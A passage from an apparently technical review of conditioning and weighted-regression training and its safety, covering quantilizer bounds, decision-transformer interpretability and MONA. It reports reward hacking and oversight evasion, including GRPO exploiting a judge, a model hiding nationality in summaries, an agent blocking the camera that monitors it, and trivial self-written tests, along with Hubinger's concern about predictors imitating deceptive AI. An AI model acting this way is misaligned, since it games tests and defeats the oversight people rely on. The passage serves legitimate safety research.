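Direct advantage regression came first on every task, but on summaries it barely beat fine-tuning on the best response, so the exponential weights added little there. Its summaries were about 50% longer than RLOO's, which may have influenced the judge.

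We can even view ordinary fine-tuning as reward-weighted regression in which every example has a reward of 1. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, treat the examples as successful responses from some policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that succeeds with probability $c$. Since $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for any positive $u$, the trained model's success rate satisfies

$$J(\theta) = c\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] \ge c\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\!\left[1 + \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]$$

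Only $\log \pi_\theta$ changes during training, and ordinary fine-tuning maximizes this term. Fine-tuning therefore raises a lower bound on the success rate, but the bound loosens as the model moves away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

An earlier method, dynamic fine-tuning, weights each example by the probability that the current model gives it. Zhu and colleagues prove that this tightens the bound, but they found that training then concentrates on fewer and fewer examples and the model drifts. They fixed this with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. After training on 10,000 medical examples, average accuracy was 33.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, 29.2% with dynamic fine-tuning and 42.0% with the penalty added. On maths, dynamic fine-tuning already worked well, and the penalty raised accuracy only from 27.8% to 28.8%. The weights in dynamic fine-tuning depend on the model's own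 confidence, so they don't measure which examples are better.

### Where conditioning stands now

Conditioning is most clearly useful when people want to adjust a model after training. Raising SteerLM's verbosity setting lengthened the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters. Wang and colleagues also used SteerLM with random settings to generate some of the responses in HelpSteer2, to get a variety of styles.

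The same flexibility lets users ask for bad behaviour. Luo and colleagues' model solved 68.5% of the problems on a maths test when given a favourable critique, but only 17.1% when given a very unfavourable one. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could request harmful scores from any model trained this way, and recommend additional checks and filters.

Conditioning has not displaced reinforcement learning on a model's own responses. Supporters of conditioning emphasize that it uses a simple, stable loss and can learn from bad or mixed responses without compressing the feedback into one number. Luo and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning needs interaction with the environment but not scalar rewards. They also found that GRPO earned higher scores from GPT-5-nano without being more accurate, which may mean it was exploiting the scores.

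The main argument for reinforcement learning is that it directly raises the average reward and lowers the probability of bad responses, whereas a conditioned model only reproduces whatever tended to precede the requested label. Russo's results also show that one round of imitating successes may improve a policy very little. Zhu and colleagues say that reinforcement learning also generalizes better than ordinary fine-tuning, but requires more resources and is less stable.

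Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar trade-off, in which feedback conditioning keeps the most information, while preference training keeps the least but is easy to scale. They warn that a model trained on critiques may learn to follow wrong ones, and note that no theory yet establishes when written feedback improves learning.

Recent work mostly adds written feedback to reinforcement learning. One reason is that methods such as GRPO get no training signal from a question if every sampled answer fails, because all the scores are equal. *MulFeRL* (2026) uses critiques to provide one in such cases.

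A critique can also help the model directly. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that earlier feedback-conditioned policies act on a request for positive feedback. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model instead reads a critique of its first answer and writes a better one. Training then teaches it to give the better answer on the first attempt, without the critique. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) combines this approach with GRPO, and *More Than a Score* (2026) lists other recent methods that use both critiques and scalar rewards.

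However, training a model to match a version of itself that has seen the feedback can lower its average reward, even if that version performs better. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves this for several common losses.

For example, suppose a model gives each of two correct answers 25% of the time and a wrong answer 50% of the time. After reading feedback, it gives the first correct answer 69.9% of the time, the second 0.1% and the wrong one 30%. One common loss, the KL divergence from the model without feedback to the model with feedback, heavily penalizes answers that the model with feedback almost never gives. A small training step therefore mainly makes the second correct answer rarer, and the wrong answer becomes more common. The paper's remedy is the cross-entropy loss on answers from the model with feedback, which makes the wrong answer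 rarer from the first step in this example.

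## Does a loss on single actions make the trained system short-sighted?

A loss on single actions doesn't make the trained system short-sighted, because the labels or weights can carry information about consequences many steps later. To judge what such training produces, we need to separate three things:

- **The horizon of the loss** is the number of actions that each term scores. For every method in this family it is one.
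- **The horizon of the labels** is how far ahead the return, advantage or rating looks. It can cover the rest of the episode or, as in Korbak and colleagues' pretraining, only the next sentence.
- **The learned computation** is what the network does to choose an action. It could recall a memorized response, or it could predict the consequences of several actions and compare them.

### Far-sighted behaviour without planning

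The robot in the earlier example can stop for a reward of 1 or continue to two doors. If the chest worth 10 is behind the left door, a robot given a target return of 10 needs only two memorized rules: continue at the start, and take the left door. It gives up an immediate reward for a larger later one, but its network doesn't have to represent the chest.

Long-horizon labels can also make planning useful. If every episode takes place in a new maze, memorized rules help little, and a network that traces routes internally can better predict which action preceded the target return. Training then favours tracing routes, even though each term of the loss scores one action. Imitating a far-sighted expert can have the same effect without return labels. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models trained to predict the next token can still write coherent paragraphs.

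Changing the consequences is one way to tell the two kinds of computation apart. If someone visibly moves the chest behind the right door, a robot with memorized rules will still go left, while a planner will go right. But a robot trained with the chest in both places might have learned to walk towards chests, so behaviour alone often can't show whether a robot is planning.

### Inside small decision transformers

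Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to settle such questions by examining a network's internal computation. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph Bloom trained a single-layer decision transformer on a small grid, where the agent earns up to 1 for reaching a goal square and −1 for hitting a wall or a randomly moving obstacle. With a target return of 0.9, the trained agent headed for the goal and avoided obstacles. With a target of 0, it avoided both the goal and the obstacles, and with a target of −1, it avoided the goal but not the obstacles.

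Bloom then disabled parts of the network by replacing their output with its average. Without one attention head, an agent with a target of 0.9 walked into obstacles. Without the other, an agent with a target of −1 entered the goal from above. The network seemed to have learned simple associations between a target, a feature of the scene and an action, such as turning away when the target is high and an obstacle is ahead. Bloom calls this a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence, and he chose training settings that made the network easier to interpret. The task also requires little planning, so the result shows that associations can be enough, but it does not show that decision transformers are unable to plan.

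*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* describes a later model with three layers and a memory of nine steps. The agent sees a ball or a key, walks down a corridor and has to turn towards the matching object. With a target of 0, it walks to the wrong object. In one of the four arrangements, an agent with a high target turns round at the end of the corridor, looks at the first object again and then chooses correctly.

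This looks like a plan to gather information, but the model apparently already has the information it needs to choose, because with a target of 0 in the same arrangement it gives the wrong turn a probability of 88%. The training data also included episodes in which a more random agent recovered from mistakes, and the model may have copied the second look from those. The analysis had not yet identified the mechanism. A follow-up, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, found that the model's representation of what it sees reflects the structure of the grid, but this doesn't show that the model predicts what will happen next.

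Other evidence is weaker. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) examines which earlier tokens a decision transformer attends to, and notes that researchers have fewer tools for these models than for language models. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) explains that attention patterns only reveal correlations, whereas interventions such as Bloom's can support causal claims. Even an intervention needs further checks, including checks for faithfulness and robustness (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

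To demonstrate planning, researchers would have to find a representation of a *future* state or outcome that is active while the network chooses its current action. They would then have to alter that representation and show that the action changes to match. Failing to find one would be only weak evidence against planning, since the network might represent the future in a form they didn't look for.

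### The argument that a predictor is safer

Some researchers think systems trained this way are safer than ordinary reinforcement learning agents because they only predict. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) call a predictor myopic if it makes each output the best possible prediction, instead of choosing early outputs that make later ones easier to predict. Such a system wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would.

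This kind of myopia concerns the accuracy of predictions, not the reward. When the robot passes up a reward of 1 to earn 10, it may be making a perfectly myopic prediction of what an agent that earned 10 would do. The argument therefore rules out one motive for long-term scheming, but the system could still plan ahead to reach the target return.

*Safety Considerations for Online Generative Modeling* makes a different argument in favor of agents that imitate people who scored highly. These agents don't have to explore dangerously, because they learn from recordings. They also pick up values that nobody wrote into the reward. If people in the data never knock over vases, the agent is unlikely to do so even if the reward ignores vases. The post describes these points as sketches and acknowledges that other offline or imitation methods share some of the advantages. The advantages also depend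 on who generated the data. Much of the D4RL data comes from partly trained or random policies, which don't reflect human caution.

### The quantilizer bound

Jessica Taylor gave this argument a precise form in 2016 with the quantilizer, a system that chooses at random among the top fraction $q$ of the options that some trusted source would produce. A maximizer instead always takes the option with the highest score. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Taylor's work in *New paper* (2015), which gives the example of a maximizer that tries to win money on the stock market and ignores the risk of crashing it.

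Conditioning a policy on a return in the top 5% ideally produces a quantilizer with $q = 0.05$, and cloning the best 10% of trajectories produces one with $q = 0.1$. If $P_\beta(\tau)$ is the probability of a trajectory under the behaviour policy, then

$$P(\tau \mid \text{top } q) = \begin{cases} P_\beta(\tau)/q & \text{if } \tau \text{ is in the top fraction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

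No trajectory becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely. For any harm $c(\tau)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid \text{top } q] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[c]$$

This holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. If one in a million recorded episodes ends in disaster, at most one in 10,000 will do so after conditioning on the top 1%. For a specific target return, the return coverage $\alpha$ replaces $q$, so rare targets weaken both this guarantee and the performance guarantees.

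Exponential weights give much less protection. Suppose ordinary episodes score 0, and one in a million scores 20 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Weighting episodes by $e^R$ gives each exploiting episode about 485 million times the weight of an ordinary one, so the exploiting episodes make up 99.8% of the new distribution. Conditioning on the top 1% raises their share to only 0.01%. The cap on the weights in advantage-weighted regression therefore has a safety benefit as well as stabilizing training.

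Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, adds an important condition. Suppose the score omits something that people care about, and this hidden part averages at least $-k$ in the demonstrations and never exceeds $c$. After quantilizing, its average is at least

$$-\frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

Without an upper limit $c$, there is no guarantee. For example, suppose half the demonstrations have a hidden value of +100 and half have −100, so they average 0. If the −100 group has the higher scores, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ imitates only that group and averages −100.

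Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks with flawed scores. The score for a hopping robot was how far it leaned forwards, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to lean and fall over. On all three tasks, cloning the highest-scoring demonstrations gave better true performance than optimizing the score. Compared with cloning *all* the demonstrations, it did clearly better only on the hopping task, with $q = 0.01$, and somewhat worse on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game, so the experiments are stronger evidence that quantilizers outperform optimizers than they are for the theory.

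### When the bound fails

In a deterministic environment, a perfectly trained policy produces the distribution of trajectories it learned to imitate, so the bound also applies to its behaviour. In a stochastic environment, the bound may not apply. Suppose human traders make a risky bet 10% of the time and, if they lose it, make a second one 10% of the time. Each bet wins half the time, and losing both bankrupts the firm.

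If any win counts as success, 5.25% of recorded episodes succeed and 0.25% end in bankruptcy. A policy conditioned on success always bets, and bets again after a loss, so it bankrupts the firm 25% of the time. This is 100 times as often as the traders did, although $1/q$ is only 19. Conditioning can make a single action at most $1/q$ times as likely, but the policy can favour risky actions again after each piece of bad luck.

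Selecting actions separately at each step also weakens the bound. If an advantage-conditioned policy keeps the best 40% of actions in every state, each action can become 2.5 times as likely, and a sequence of ten can become about 9,500 times as likely. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to Markov decision processes by treating the unknown harm as a penalty added to the rewards. That assumption excludes harms that arise only from a particular combination of steps.

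A target above every return in the data has zero coverage, so the bound is infinite. Such targets can still work. Chen and colleagues found that their model sometimes beat the best recorded score in the Atari game Seaquest. But the policy is then doing something new, and we can't tell from the data how safe it is.

Finally, the factor compounds when an agent repeatedly learns from its own best episodes. With $q = 0.05$, it is 20 after one round and 3.2 million after five. *Safety Considerations for Online Generative Modeling* predicts that new behaviour will spread slowly at first, which would give people time to intervene, and suggests always taking perhaps half the training data from people. The table shows how this works out for an agent that always aims for the top 5% of its training data, when a trick that scores higher than any honest play occurs in one of 10,000 human episodes.

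| Round | Trick's share, training on the latest episodes | Trick's share, half the data from people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (people) | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 80% | 21% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

People do have some warning, but the trick takes over within four rounds with or without the human data. Adding human data only slows its growth from a factor of 20 per round to about 10, because the agent still selects the highest-scoring data from the mixture.

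*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizers offer little advantage over plain imitation, because they are more dangerous to the extent that they are more powerful. The post mentions a technique in Taylor's paper meant to avoid this trade-off, but the post's author could not follow the argument for it. A reply to the post says that imitation is the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximizers. It adds that unsafe training data are a bigger problem than the statistical trade-off.

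### What an unusually good outcome implies

A model conditioned on a very good result may infer a bad explanation for it. Hubinger and colleagues stress that users can condition a model only on *observations*. Users can specify that a camera shows a diamond in a vault, but not that the diamond is there, because someone may have put a picture in front of the camera. A return label is also an observation, since it records what the scoring system registered.

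Suppose one episode in 10,000 involves tampering that always produces a perfect score. If 1% of episodes reach a perfect score without tampering, conditioning on a perfect score leads to tampering about 1% of the time. If only one episode in 10,000 does, tampering occurs 50% of the time, and if one in a million does, 99% of the time. Asking for a better result therefore helps only while honest success is more common than cheating. Hubinger and colleagues derive the same kind of limit for powerful AI systems that could fake the evidence of success.

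Their main concern is that a predictor might imitate such a system. In 1990, a very strong game of chess almost certainly came from people, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, a language model asked for research far beyond human ability might predict what an advanced AI would write, including one that aims to deceive its readers. This could happen even if the training data contains no text from such an AI. The predictor needn't be superhuman either, because even a rough imitation of a manipulative system could do harm.

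A small robot policy can tamper with its sensors only if its training data contain similar behavior or it happens to generalize that way. A model with broad knowledge of the world could infer that a score was too high to have been earned honestly, and then predict the actions of someone who cheated, even without a recorded trick to copy. How often real models do this is an empirical question.

Hubinger and colleagues consider several replies:

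- **Describe a world with less advanced AI.** The user could condition on a disaster that destroyed chip factories. This makes future AI less likely, but doesn't rule out a deceptive AI that already exists and faked the reports.
- **Remove AI-written text from the training data.** The model might then learn to predict only human authors, though an AI could still influence what people write.
- **Split the work into smaller requests.** Each request is then more plausible on its own. Feeding the answers back into the model would undo this, because a year's research appearing overnight is even less likely than the original request.
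- **Ask for less.** Users could request only what a capable person might plausibly produce.

The last option gives up the most capability but follows most directly from the arithmetic. Hubinger and colleagues expect even the other methods to stop working somewhere above human level. They still regard careful conditioning as the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work from such models.

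### Shortening the horizon of the labels

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) tries to make the training signal itself short-sighted about real outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, in which an agent earns a high reward through a strategy its developers wouldn't want. At each step the agent learns to maximize

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

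where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can look far ahead but must not use what actually happened after the action. The agent can therefore learn long plans that make sense to the overseer, but training gives it no reason to set up a later trick that the overseer doesn't foresee.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

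- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on better ones. With MONA it earned less measured reward, but its code was better.
- **Loan decisions.** A model summarized an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In this artificial dataset, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.
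- **Blocking a camera.** An agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. Agents that optimized over many steps blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes in. The MONA agent didn't.

In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished each episode, and the result of its decision served as the approval for the summary. The model again learned to hide nationality, even though it was still optimizing only one step. This matters for all the supervised methods because a critic also estimates what follows an action under a fixed policy, so a one-step loss with outcome-based labels has the same feature that made MONA fail.

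The table applies this to the camera, assuming the recorded data include some episodes in which an agent blocked it and scored twice.

| Method | What the label or reward reflects | Learns to block the camera? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Nothing | As often as in the data |
| Return conditioning | Recorded rewards until the end | Yes, with a high target |
| Advantage weighting | A critic's estimate of later rewards | More often than in the data, if blocking raised the average return |
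| MONA | An overseer's forecast | Only if the overseer approves |

MONA can't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that contains the expected test answers, and the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer. It also won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate, like move 37, with which the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts in 2016. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, and their tests with language models had only two steps.

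A short-sighted training signal also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted system. MONA removes reinforcement learning's incentive for multi-step hacks, but a model could still pursue them because of a character it acquired elsewhere in its training.
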